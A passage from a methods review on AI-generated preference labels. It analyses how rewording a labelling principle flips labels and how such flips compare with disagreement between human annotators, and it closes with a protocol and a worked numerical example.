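A valid estimate requires at least two people who each judge the same pairs twice. The estimate is the share of pairs on which they disagree the same way both times, minus the share on which they disagree both times but swap sides. In the example above, this is 14.4% − 1.6% = 12.8%. With 500 pairs, the 95% interval for those two people would be about ±3 percentage points. Generalising to other people would require more annotators.

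The second round should come long enough after the first for people to forget their answers, because remembered answers make them look too consistent and inflate the estimate. It should also reverse the order of the responses, and ideally use another faithful wording of the principle. The same count then estimates

(p₁ − q₁)(p₂ − q₂)

where the numbers mark the two rounds. If the two people differ only under one order or wording, one of the factors is zero and the pair contributes nothing. This matches the definition of content disagreement, which has to survive such changes.

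Hardly any dataset allows this calculation. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used preference datasets rarely have the same person judge the same response more than once. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public preference datasets have either a single annotator per item or one merged label. *Consistency is Key* (2023), a systematic review of language research, also found that studies rarely report how well annotators agree with themselves.

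| Study | What people judged | Several people per item? | Same person asked again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Which response they prefer | No, only their own queries | Yes, 75 comparisons |
| Zhang and colleagues | Which response is better | Yes, 3 to 5 | None reported |
| Li and colleagues | Harmfulness of prompts | Yes, 100 | No |
| Jafari and colleagues | Quality and safety of single responses | Yes, 3 | None reported |
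| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | Similarity of two responses | Yes | Yes |

Only the last study has both kinds of data, and it doesn't measure preferences. Cost doesn't justify this gap. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 500 of 10,000 labels adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Each item in that example has only one annotator, so collecting both kinds of data would also require a second person to label the 500 repeated items twice. The added cost would then be $750, or 15% of the original budget.

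## How often do AI labels match human labels, and does wording change that?

In recent studies, AI labellers sometimes match individual people more often than people match each other, and sometimes much less often. These match rates don't measure how much the labels depend on wording, because two wordings of a principle can match human labels at the same rate and still produce different labels for many pairs.

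### Agreement in studies from 2025 and 2026

Agreement is highest when there is a correct answer to compare with. Han and colleagues asked 54 models and three people to score nearly 2,000 answers as right, partly right or wrong against a reference answer. The average kappa between two people was 0.801. Four models, which the researchers call "super-consistent", had an average kappa of 0.804 to 0.813 with the individual people, and another 23 came close to the human figure. The models may have had a small advantage, because each model's score was the average of two verdicts and each person gave only one.

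*Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap for preferences, with models agreeing with people more often than people agreed with each other. Two researchers ranked four research proposals on each of ten topics by criteria such as novelty and feasibility. Their rankings agreed on which of two proposals was better, or that the two were tied, in only 44.0% of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with a person in 63.7% to 65.0% of cases.

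Most of this gap comes from ties. The two people picked opposite winners in 10.0% of cases, and a model and a person did so about as often, in 7.3% to 10.0%. In another 46.0% of cases, one person called a tie and the other picked a winner, possibly because one called ties often and the other rarely did. A model that rarely calls ties would then match the second person well and the first badly, and its average agreement with them would be higher than their agreement with each other. With two people and ten topics, the result may also reflect these two more than people in general.

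Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, found that models did worse than people. Three people and five models rated 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows the study's correlations, where 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly.

| Study | What they judged | Measure | Model and person | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
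| Han and colleagues | Correctness, given a reference answer | Kappa | 0.804–0.813 (top four models) | 0.801 |
| Ma and colleagues | Which research proposal is better | Exact agreement, with ties | 63.7–65.0% | 44.0% |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whether an answer meets the task's requirements | Correlation | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whether the language is acceptable | Correlation | 0.207 | 0.357 |
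| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whether the answer contains hallucinations | Correlation | 0.239 | 0.364 |

On language and hallucinations, the models agreed with each other (0.356) about as much as the people did (0.349), but they agreed much less with the people. Agreement among several AI labellers therefore doesn't show that they agree with people.

Mukherjee and colleagues also had models choose the better of two answers to health questions, which is closer to a preference label. Kappa was 0.445 between models but only 0.128 between models and people. The dataset merges its annotators' labels, so we can't compare the 0.128 with how well the annotators agreed with each other. If they often disagreed, no labeller could have matched them well.

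### How a model can exceed human agreement

A labeller can agree with people more often than they agree with each other just by always giving the most popular answer. If 80% of people prefer the frank heartburn response, a labeller that always picks it agrees with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time. Two randomly chosen people agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), because either might be in the minority.

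In general, if a share p of people prefer the more popular response, the labeller's advantage on that pair is at most

p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

The gap between a labeller's best possible agreement with a person and the agreement between two people is zero when people are unanimous or evenly split, and it peaks at 12.5 percentage points when they split 75 to 25. For a whole dataset, the best possible agreement depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. When two people agree on 70% of pairs, a labeller can agree with a person on at most about 82% if every pair splits people in the same proportion, but on only 70% if people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

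An AI labeller can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, yet make mistakes that no person would make. If people are unanimous on half of the pairs and split 80 to 20 on the rest, two people agree 84% of the time. A labeller that always picks the popular response on the disputed pairs, but gets one in twenty of the unanimous pairs wrong, agrees with a random person 87.5% of the time. A developer would probably still prefer the person's labels on the unanimous pairs.

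This makes some published results less impressive. Norman and colleagues reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with human labels on MT-Bench 84.9% of the time, slightly above the 81% to 82% agreement between people when ties were dropped. A labeller could reach 84.9% by predicting the majority label. In the study by Ma and colleagues, even a perfect predictor couldn't have exceeded 72% agreement, since it could match both people on the 44% of cases where they agreed but only one of them on the other 56%.

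Han and colleagues say that their super-consistent models may be more reliable than people or may oversimplify complex judgments. The models may also just have given the most common human verdict slightly more often than a typical person did. They exceeded the human figure by at most 0.012. Mixtral 8x22B scored highest, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.768, but these scores aren't enough to conclude that Mixtral is the better judge of correctness.

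### Comparing a model with an average of people

Models can appear to match human ratings better than people do if the models are compared with an average of several people's ratings while people are compared with each other individually. When Mukherjee and colleagues examined ratings of whether an answer meets the task's requirements, five models had an average correlation of 0.418 with individual people, below the 0.474 between two people. The models' correlation rose to 0.519 when they were compared with the average of all three people's ratings. Comparing 0.519 with 0.474 would make the models appear to beat people, even though the underlying ratings were the same.

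The increase comes from averaging, which cancels some of each person's quirks and slips. If people's ratings are about equally spread out, the correlation with an average of k people is

r(model, average) = r(model, person) × √( k / (1 + (k − 1) × r(person, person)) )

With three people, this gives 0.418 × √(3 / 1.948) = 0.519, exactly the published figure. So averaging explains the whole increase.

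A fair comparison measures models and people against the same target. Mukherjee and colleagues set aside one of three people at a time and compared both that person and the models with the average of the other two. They report the results as angles, which can be converted to correlations. On task requirements, the correlations were about 0.49 for the models and 0.55 for the person set aside. The best of the five models reached about 0.57, slightly above the person, but on language and hallucinations even the best model was well below the person.

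### Flips that cancel

Agreement with people is also a poor test of whether rewording a principle changes the labels. Let a be the share of labels that a rewording flips towards the human label, and b the share that it flips away. With two possible labels,

flip rate = a + b

change in agreement = a − b

The change in agreement can't be larger than the flip rate, but it can be much smaller. Suppose a labeller matches people on 750 of 1,000 pairs, and a rewording flips 100 of its labels. If 50 of the flipped labels now match the human label and the other 50 no longer do, the labeller still matches people on 750 pairs, even though a tenth of its labels have changed.

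The two agreement rates don't rule out a high flip rate either. A label that flips must differ from the human label under one of the two wordings, so the flip rate can't exceed the sum of the two rates of disagreement with human labels. If both wordings match human labels 75% of the time, the flip rate could be anything from 0% to 50%.

Flips that cancel in this way can still make a preference model more cautious. In the example, all 100 flips might go from frank responses to cautious ones. If people preferred the cautious response on half of those pairs, agreement wouldn't change.

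Chance also produces small changes in agreement. If 100 of 1,000 labels flip without regard to what people chose, agreement will typically rise or fall by about one percentage point. A developer who edits a principle and sees agreement rise by a point therefore has little reason to think the new version is better. Flips are especially likely to cancel out on pairs where people are evenly split, because each flip is about as likely to agree with the annotator's choice as to disagree with it.

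A stable ranking can hide even more label changes than a stable accuracy score can. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to check the replies of 26 chatbots for behaviour such as flattery and fostering emotional dependence. Replacing it with GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro barely changed the chatbots' ranking, with a rank correlation of at least 0.96. But the chatbots' violation rates ranged from 13.8% to 67.3%, so a new labeller could reverse many verdicts without changing the order much. The high correlation is therefore little evidence that the labellers agreed on individual replies.

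### Two labelling prompts from 2023

An early experiment by Lee and colleagues shows why the number of changed labels matters. They tested 11 labelling prompts with PaLM 2, Google's main language model in 2023, and compared the labels with human preferences. For summaries of Reddit posts, labels from a short prompt that asked which summary was better matched human preferences 76.1% of the time, and labels from a longer prompt matched 78.0%.

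These prompts differ in much more than wording. The longer one defines coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and has the model explain its reasoning before it chooses. Adding only the definitions raised agreement to 77.4%, and adding only the reasoning step raised it to 77.5%. None of the 11 prompts simply paraphrased another.

The gain of 1.9 points means that at least 1.9% of the labels changed, but by the limit above, the share could be as high as 45.9%. Lee and colleagues don't report the actual share. On helpfulness in dialogue, the labels from the short prompt and the long one both matched human labels 67.8% of the time. Some of the labels very likely changed anyway, because the long prompt added detailed instructions and written reasoning.

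Lee and colleagues then trained two summarisers, one on the labels from each prompt. People preferred the summariser trained with the longer prompt 59% of the time, or 55% after correcting for summary length. The researchers suggest that small gains in agreement may lead to noticeable improvements, but warn that they compared only two trained models.

Another explanation is that many more labels changed than the 1.9 points suggest, and that their content mattered more than their rate of agreement with people. The reasoning may also have made the labels more confident, as it did in Constitutional AI. Two other results make it doubtful that agreement was what counted:

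- The reward model trained on the longer prompt's labels predicted human preferences less accurately (74.2%) than the one trained on the short prompt's labels (77.9%), yet it produced the preferred summariser.
- A much smaller labeller matched people only 62.7% of the time, but the summariser trained on its labels beat the starting model in 68% of comparisons. The summariser trained with the large labeller and the short prompt did so in 63%. People judged these in separate sessions, so the five-point gap may not be real, but there is no sign that 13 points of lost agreement did much damage.

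Lee and colleagues also compare their labeller's 78.0% agreement with the 73% to 77% agreement among people on the same dataset, and conclude that the labeller performs well. The comparison favours the labeller, because they tested it only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident. People would probably agree with each other more often on those pairs too.

### The Chatbot Arena test

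Messing tested whether averaging labels across prompts and labellers makes them more accurate. The data were 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, each with a human vote. Three models labelled every comparison under five prompts, once by rating each response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between the two. The table shows how often the result matched the human vote when both picked a winner.

| Method | One labeller, one prompt | Three labellers, five prompts |
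|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 67.0% | 74.9% |
| Pairwise choices | 68.3% | 71.9% |

These figures leave out any comparison that the person or the labellers called a tie, which may make the averaged ratings look better than they are. Messing treats two average ratings as a tie if they are less than half a point apart. A single labeller's ratings are whole numbers, so they tie only if they are equal. If the averages tie more often on close comparisons, the averaged results leave out more of the hardest cases than the single-labeller results do.

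If averaging over wordings made AI labels match human labels more often, that would be a sign that the labels change with the wording, even if every wording had the same match rate. For example, if three wordings each match people on 70% of pairs and their errors are independent, the majority label matches on 78.4%. If all three make the same errors, the majority label still matches on only 70%. Comparing the match rates of the individual wordings would not distinguish these two cases.

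We can't credit the gains in the table to wording, though, because other things changed at the same time:

- The baseline used only GPT-OSS-120B, and the average added Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, which may be better or worse at predicting votes.
- Each labeller ran once per prompt at a temperature of 1.0, so averaging over prompts also averaged out rerun noise.
- For pairwise choices, the average covered both orders of the responses and the baseline only one. Order matters here, since Gemini picked the first response about 76% of the time when it picked a winner.

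Order and rerun noise could account for much of the 3.6-point gain on pairwise choices. But wording might also matter more than the gain suggests, if the two added labellers were worse than the first and lowered the average.

A simulation by Messing comes closer to separating prompts from labellers. It estimates how many rating points a developer could gain on the leaderboard by submitting 27 versions of a chatbot and publishing only the best score. The expected gain was 56 points with one prompt and one labeller, 46 with either five prompts or three labellers, and 32 with both. Because five prompts helped about as much as three labellers, wording may well have contributed to the gain on ratings. But the simulation measures luck in leaderboard scores rather than agreement on individual pairs, and the five prompts again include noise from five runs.

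Rewording the prompt did little to reduce disagreement over ties, which are a large source of disagreement on this site. Messing tried four versions of the pairwise prompt, ranging from one that allowed a tie only if the responses were indistinguishable to one that copied the site's voting buttons. The AI labellers called ties in between 0.5% and 5.9% of comparisons, while people did so in roughly 35%. Even changing the standard for a tie, which goes beyond paraphrasing, didn't bring the labellers close to the human rate.

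Agreement varied more in a smaller test, where nine people judged which country each of 50 chatbot responses favoured. Messing compared their majority verdicts with those from 45 combinations of prompt, labeller and temperature. The combinations matched the majority 66% to 84% of the time, and 76.3% on average. That range is wide enough to matter to anyone who picks a single combination, but it amounts to a difference of only nine of the 50 responses, and it again reflects the choice of labeller as well as the wording.

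A study could isolate the effect of wording by averaging one labeller's choices over five faithful wordings and comparing the result with the average of five reruns of one wording, keeping the response order balanced in both. The Chatbot Arena data already contain one labeller's choices under five prompts, so only the reruns would need to be added.

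## Do wording flips fall on the cases people dispute?

The evidence is mixed. When Weng and colleagues reworded a safety policy, labellers changed their labels about as often on clear records as on ambiguous ones. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, changing the prompt changed labels two to four times as often on texts that human coders had disagreed on as on other texts, but those prompts differed in content as well as wording. No published study seems to have tested this for preference labels.

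Two labellers with the same flip rate can pose very different problems, depending on which pairs flip. Suppose people all agree on 700 of 1,000 pairs and split evenly on the other 300. A new wording flips 50 more labels than reruns would for each of two labellers.

| | 700 pairs people agree on | 300 pairs people dispute | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller A | 5 flips (0.7%) | 45 flips (15%) | 50 flips (5%) |
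| Labeller B | 45 flips (6.4%) | 5 flips (1.7%) | 50 flips (5%) |

Two people would disagree on half of the disputed pairs, or 15% of all pairs. Compared with that, an excess of 5% is fairly small for labeller A, because most of its flips fall on disputed pairs, where half of people would choose each label. The same excess is more serious for labeller B, because most of its flips fall on pairs where people never disagree, and each of those flips involves a label that nobody would have given.

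Flips on disputed pairs can still do harm. If most of them go towards caution, the developer has settled the dispute without noticing.

### The item-level test

To test whether wording flips fall on the cases people dispute, a researcher would ask several people to label each pair, group the pairs by how evenly people split, and run the AI labeller at least twice under each wording. The researcher would then compare the groups' excess flip rates, meaning how often labels change between wordings minus how often they change between runs of the same wording. The subtraction is needed because the labeller may also disagree with itself more often on hard pairs.

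A few votes per pair are not enough to sort the pairs reliably. If 80% of people prefer one response, three people will still be unanimous 52% of the time, so the "agreed" group will contain many disputed pairs. Some easy pairs will end up in the "disputed" group because people make slips or answer without any real opinion, which Ghafouri and colleagues think is common. Both errors make the groups look more alike than they are.

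Asking for a single answer can also hide ambiguity. Guerdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that many items have more than one correct rating. If two people find both heartburn responses acceptable but happen to pick the same one, the pair looks clear. Letting people mark every answer they consider defensible would reveal that they accept both.

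Rerun noise can also distort the comparison because it shrinks the measured wording effect. If reruns disagree on 20% of disputed pairs and 2% of agreed ones, a true effect of 10% in both groups would be measured as 6% and 9.6%. Wording flips would then seem more common among the agreed pairs.

### Clear and ambiguous safety records

Weng and colleagues drew 300 records from ASSEBench, a collection of agent records introduced in *AgentAuditor* (2025). Each record has one human label under a strict standard and one under a lenient standard. They chose 150 clear records, whose two labels match, and 150 ambiguous records, whose labels differ. GPT-5.4-mini judged all 300, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 judged 100 of the clear records and 50 of the ambiguous ones. The table shows excess flip rates under faithful rewrites.

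| Labeller | Clear records (95% interval) | Ambiguous records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.7% (0.2% to 5.3%) | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% (1.3% to 5.6%) | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% (0.7% to 6.9%) | 3.3% |

With unreadable answers left out, Gemini 3 Flash had an excess of 6.5% on clear records. Counting those answers as flips gives 21.5% on clear records and 25.9% on ambiguous ones.

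The wording effect therefore doesn't come only from ambiguous records. Weng and colleagues also conclude that sensitivity to rewriting is a property of the labeller rather than the record, but they have too little data to show this. For GPT-5.4-mini, a rough 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity between ambiguous and clear records runs from −3 to +5 percentage points, so ambiguous records could easily be twice as sensitive as clear ones.

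The sorting is also questionable because it counts a record as ambiguous if its label depends on the standard, whether or not people disagree about the record. Everyone might agree that an agent's small lapse fails a strict standard and passes a lenient one. People might also disagree about a record that gets the same label under both standards.

The labellers' reactions to a real change in strictness add to the doubt. The published percentages imply that this comparison used 150 clear records and 50 ambiguous ones. A labeller that matched the human labels would have changed its verdict on every ambiguous record and no clear ones, which is 25% of all records. The four main labellers changed 34% to 78% of their verdicts on ambiguous records, but also 30% to 68% on clear ones. By this standard, all four changed too many verdicts overall, even Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which seemed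 to change too few when half the records were assumed to be ambiguous. The two written policies may differ more than the two human standards do. Either way, the human labels are a poor guide to which records are borderline for these labellers, and that alone could make the flip rates in the two groups similar.

### How many flips are unreasonable?

Weng and colleagues also sorted the flips into "explainable" and "unreasonable" ones. A flip is unreasonable if the record is clear and the rewrite is faithful. It is explainable if the record is ambiguous or the rewrite was meant to change the policy slightly. Across the four main labellers, they classed 53% to 72% of flips as explainable and 18% to 43% as unreasonable, with a small remainder in between.

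The second kind of explainable flip may be a proper response to a changed policy, and it is unrelated to ambiguity. A high share of explainable flips therefore doesn't show that flips fall on disputed cases.

The shares also depend heavily on the design. Three of the five rewrites were faithful. If flips were equally likely for every record and rewrite, the unreasonable share would be 30% for GPT-5.4-mini, because half of its records were clear (0.5 × 3/5). It would be 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, because two thirds of their records were clear. The published shares are 18% for GPT-5.4-mini, 31% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 43% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Even the highest share, DeepSeek-V3.2's, is therefore close to the share expected from random flips. GPT-5.4-mini's lower share may mean that its flips are more likely on ambiguous records, but these counts include rerun noise, which could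 be more common on those records.

When moved exceptions are left out, the unreasonable range falls to 15–34%. Weng and colleagues treat this as a conservative estimate, but the same arithmetic explains most of the decrease, because leaving out any one of the three faithful rewrites would lower the expected shares from 30% and 40% to 25% and 33%.

Only about a tenth of the records in the source data are ambiguous. With that mix, the rates in the table above imply that 86% to 91% of excess flips would fall on clear records, mostly because there are so many more of them.

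The share of flips that count as unreasonable also doesn't measure how often a labeller flips. GPT-5.6-sol showed no excess flips under faithful rewrites, yet 31% of its flips count as unreasonable. Weng and colleagues combine their measures into a score from 0 to 1, and the 31% alone lowers this labeller's score to 0.54, or "fragile". The excess flip rate on clear records would be a better input to the score.

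Even a flip on a clear record may be an improvement. In one of their examples, an agent correctly refuses a plainly illegal request, and the labeller labels the refusal unsafe on every rerun. Moving the exception to the front of the policy changes the verdict to safe, which is right if the refusal was correct. The flip still shows that the labeller is unstable, but a developer would want to know how many flips on clear cases move towards the human label and how many move away.

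### Do labellers flip on the same records?

If flips fell mainly on inherently disputable records, different labellers should tend to flip on the same ones. In the study by Weng and colleagues, for every pair of labellers, both flipped on fewer than 20% of the records where at least one did. For two of the pairs, this overlap was below 5%.

An overlap below 20% can occur even if all flips fall on ambiguous records. Suppose two labellers each flip on 10% of records. If they flip independently, the overlap will be about 5%. If all their flips fall at random within the same ambiguous third of the records, the overlap will still be only about 18%. The two pairs below 5% are better evidence against this concentration, provided those labellers flip on about 10% of records.

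Low overlap does make majority votes more attractive. Weng and colleagues show that if three labellers flip independently on a clear record, a faithful rewrite flips their majority verdict with a probability of at most 3u², where u is the average probability that a single labeller flips. They then set u to 0.35, the unreasonable share of flips, and get a limit of 0.37, which would make voting useless. But u is the rate of flips per record. With a rate of about 8%, close to the raw flip rate of most of these labellers, the limit is about 2%.

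### Texts that split human coders

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* sorts texts by whether people actually disagreed about their labels. Three political scientists each answered a yes-or-no question about each of 1,400 texts from 14 studies, such as whether a speech treats climate change as a security threat. They agreed on 1,005 and split on 395. Seven models then labelled the texts under 64 prompts, made by including or leaving out each of six components, such as the definition, the classification rules and a request for step-by-step reasoning.

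The study reports disagreement between prompts as 2p(1 − p), in effect a mean pairwise flip rate, where p is the share of prompts that give a "yes". The first two columns combine the study's separate results for tasks with high and low coder agreement. The last two columns show how many texts changed label at least once in ten reruns of one prompt at temperature 1.

| Model | Flip rate, coders agree | Flip rate, coders split | Changed on rerun, coders agree | Changed on rerun, coders split |
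|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.7% | 17.3% | 11.2% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.8% | 11.9% | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.4% | 14.1% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 6.4% | 14.1% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.2% | 17.6% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5% | 21.7% | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 20.0% | 18.4% | 11.9% | 15.0% |

For every model except Mistral 7B, the oldest, different prompts produced different labels much more often on texts the coders had disagreed about. Noise might explain part of this for GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B, whose labels also varied most between reruns on those texts. It can't explain the result for Qwen2.5 7B or the Gemma models, whose labels rarely changed on a rerun.

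These six models flipped far less often on texts the coders agreed about, but 41% to 54% of their flips still fell on those texts because the coders agreed about many more texts than they disputed.

The prompts aren't paraphrases of each other, so these results are limited evidence about wording. A prompt without classification rules leaves more to the model's judgment, which should matter most on texts that people read differently. Faithful rewording keeps the rules, so its effects won't necessarily concentrate on those texts.

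Comparisons between tasks give a similar but weaker hint. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026), five models judged the same items under an original prompt and four paraphrases. Average kappa across prompts was 0.47 for correctness and 0.69 for whether an answer follows from the evidence, but only 0.26 to 0.39 for dialogue qualities such as whether a reply is interesting. However, the dialogue questions had yes-or-no answers while the other two used a five-point scale, which also affects kappa.

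The *JudgeSense* data could provide a first test for preferences, since human votes were unanimous on all but 32 of its 130 pairs. If the average excess of 4.5% came entirely from those 32 pairs, the excess among them would be about 18%. Bellibatlu and colleagues could check this without new labels, although the estimate from 32 pairs would be rough.

### Does a labeller's uncertainty track human disagreement?

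Wording flips should fall mainly on disputed pairs if the labeller's probabilities are close to 50% on those pairs and far from it on the rest. A small shift in probability would then flip only the disputed ones.

In some classification tasks, models are less certain about the items people dispute. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models expressed more uncertainty on questions where three human annotators agreed less. In *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026), two models concentrated their probabilities more on items in the BABE dataset where annotators agreed more, though the pattern was weaker for a third. Models also disagree with each other more where people disagree. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* compared 13 models, two of which differed from each other on about 9% of the texts where the human coders agreed and 26% of the texts where the coders split.

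The results for preferences are much less encouraging. Zhang and colleagues let an AI labeller call a tie and counted how often it picked a winner instead. In MultiPref, it picked a winner on 73.8% of pairs where human preferences diverged and 73.1% of pairs with high agreement. In HelpSteer2, the figures were 57.3% and 64.6%. Picking a winner isn't necessarily wrong when most people prefer one response, but a developer looking at these verdicts would get almost no warning that people disagree.

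Reward models have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a small gap between two responses' scores identifies pairs on which annotators strongly disagree. They measured how often a disputed pair looks more doubtful than an agreed one, which random guessing would get right 50% of the time. Ordinary reward models reached only 40% to 49%. Models trained to predict the spread of human opinion did better, and the best reached 65%.

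Written reasoning can also hide a labeller's uncertainty. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measured the spread of a labeller's probabilities with and without written reasoning. When GPT-4o chose between MT-Bench responses, the average standard deviation of its judgments, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it. Labels made with reasoning therefore show little uncertainty to compare with human disagreement.

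A labeller can also be consistent on cases where people disagree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared human and AI grades for Thai bar-exam essays. The human examiners split over three cases that the grading rules didn't cover, but none of 26 models adopted the minority examiner's reading. On the other 12 cases, agreement (alpha) was similar among the human examiners (0.73) and among a panel of three models (0.79). Models that share one reading of a disputed case may keep it under every wording, so a dispute can remain even when few labels flip.

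A labeller can also be uncertain because it lacks knowledge rather than because people disagree. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (2026) separates these two causes by using existing human labels to learn how far to trust the labeller's prediction on each item. In a test with dice whose true bias was known, the labeller's stated confidence did not predict its actual error. To find out whether wording flips fall on disputed pairs, a developer therefore needs labels from several people on at least a sample of the pairs.

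## How can wording effects and human disagreement be put on one scale?

A fair comparison gives people and the AI labeller the same pairs and answer options, applies the same formula to both sets of labels, and subtracts each side's disagreement with itself. No published study seems to have done all this for preference labels. The closest study is about offensive language and changes the task design instead of the wording.

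Most papers take their figure for human agreement from another source. *The Coin Flip Judge?* compares its AI labellers' 86% consistency with the 81% agreement between people on MT-Bench. The 86% is how often one run of an AI labeller matches that labeller's majority verdict. The 81% is how often different people agreed with each other on a different set of questions, excluding ties. A better human comparison for the 86% would be how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question twice.

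*MindTailor* (2026), which tests a system for personalised emotional support, handles ties more carefully. Its AI labellers agreed with each other on 66% to 76% of comparisons when ties were included, which the paper compares with 63% for people. When ties were excluded, the figures were 82% to 91% for the AI labellers and 81% for people. But the human figures again come from MT-Bench, so the AI labellers may have agreed more often only because the emotional-support replies were easier to tell apart than the MT-Bench ones.

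### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Draw about 500 pairs at random from the data that need labels, and keep the close calls. Give the same pairs to people and to the AI labeller.
2. Show both the same principle and make both choose one response. A follow-up question can ask whether the other choice would also have been reasonable, which records near-ties without adding a third answer.
3. Collect at least five paraphrases, preferably from different writers, and have several readers certify that they keep the meaning. Mix in some rewrites that change it, to check that the readers notice.
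4. Run the labeller at least twice under every wording and in both response orders, with the settings that will produce the real labels. Five wordings take 10,000 calls.
5. Have four people judge each pair, and ask two of them to judge it again a few weeks later. This takes 3,000 human labels. Everyone should read the same wording of the principle for a given pair the first time. Half of the repeats can switch to another wording, which would also show how often rewording changes people's answers.
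6. For people, take the rate at which two of them disagree and subtract the average rate at which they disagree with themselves under the same wording. For the labeller, take the flip rate between two wordings and subtract the average repeat disagreement. Compare single labels with single labels, never with a majority, and treat response order the same way on both sides.
7. Resample whole pairs, keeping all their human and AI labels together, to get 95% intervals for the difference between the two corrected rates and for their ratio. To generalise to other people and other wordings, resample those as well.

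The ratio is easier to interpret than the difference, but it becomes unstable when people's corrected disagreement is close to zero. A study should therefore report both.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. People disagree with each other on 30% of pairs and with themselves on 15%, which leaves 15 percentage points of stable disagreement. The labeller's answers differ on 8% of pairs between wordings and on 3% between reruns of the same wording, which leaves 5 points for the effect of wording. The ratio of the labeller's figure to the human one is 8/30, or 0.27, before subtracting self-disagreement and 5/15, or 0.33, after. It rises because self-disagreement makes up half of the human figure but only three eighths of the labeller's.

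Now suppose people disagree with themselves on 25% of pairs and everything else stays the same. Only 5 points of stable human disagreement remain, so the corrected ratio rises to 1.0, while the raw ratio stays at 0.27.

| | People disagree with themselves on 15% | People disagree with themselves on 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Stable human disagreement | 15 points | 5 points |
| Excess flip rate of the labeller | 5 points | 5 points |
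| Difference (95% interval) | 10 points (6 to 14) | 0 points (−3 to 3) |
| Raw ratio | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Corrected ratio (95% interval) | 0.33 (0.2 to 0.5) | 1.0 (0.5 to 2.0) |
| Ratio after also undoing the shrinkage from slips | 0.25 | 0.53 |

The intervals are approximate and assume 500 pairs, two people, two wordings, two judgments from each person and under each wording, and random slips that are equally likely on every pair. Even with that many pairs, the second column is compatible with a wording effect half as large as human disagreement or twice as large.

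Slips reduce the human rate more than the labeller's because people slip more often in this example. Correcting for slips gives 21 points for people and about 5 for the labeller in the first column, and 10 and 5 in the second. The ratio of 1.0 describes single labels as a developer would receive them, while 0.53 better reflects the underlying preferences.

The second column is plausible. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people disagreed with themselves on an estimated 22% to 35% of two-way choices. The responses in each pair were not near-duplicates, because a model had ranked up to 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 whose responses differed most in substance. A developer who assumes that people are consistent could therefore wrongly conclude that wording hardly matters, when it matters as much as the choice of person.

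### The same tweets for people and models

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label the 3,000 tweets from Kern and colleagues' earlier experiment on screen layouts. Each model decided whether a tweet contained offensive language and whether it contained hate speech. The researchers combined three choices into 12 task designs:

- The model answered both questions together with offensive language first, both together with hate speech first, or each in a separate call.
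- It received one tweet at a time or six.
- It gave a confidence score with each label or only the label.

Every model ran three times under every design at temperature 1, which produced about 756,000 labels for each question. The definitions and basic instructions stayed the same, so the study doesn't measure sensitivity to paraphrasing.

Median kappa was 0.91 between reruns of one design and 0.76 between designs. The 0.76 is based on the most common label from three runs, which filters out some noise, so single labels from two designs would probably agree less. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and design. Design choices also affected models differently. For example, putting six tweets in one prompt raised the share of hate speech labels for three models and lowered it for four.

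To compare models with people, Reiter and colleagues measured how much the share of tweets given each label varied between designs. They used only the six designs without confidence scores, because the human annotators hadn't given any. The first two rows below show their results.

| Standard deviation between designs, in percentage points | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| People, five screen layouts | 3.3 | 2.7 |
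| Single models, six designs | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| Average of the seven models, six designs (approximate) | 3.5 | 1.7 |

Reiter and colleagues conclude that the variation for models was 1.4 times the human figure for offensive language and 1.9 times for hate speech. They acknowledge that people and models didn't get the same designs. Half of the model designs put six tweets in one prompt, which had the largest average effect on offensive language, lowering the share by 5.9 points.

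A bigger problem is that the human figures average over many annotators in each layout, so individual reactions largely cancel out, while each model figure describes a single model. The last row of the table removes this difference by averaging over the seven models, assuming that the study's average effects simply add up. Averaged this way, the models vary about as much as people on offensive language and less on hate speech. The published ratios are still useful to a developer who relies on a single model, but they don't show that a model is more sensitive to task design than a person.

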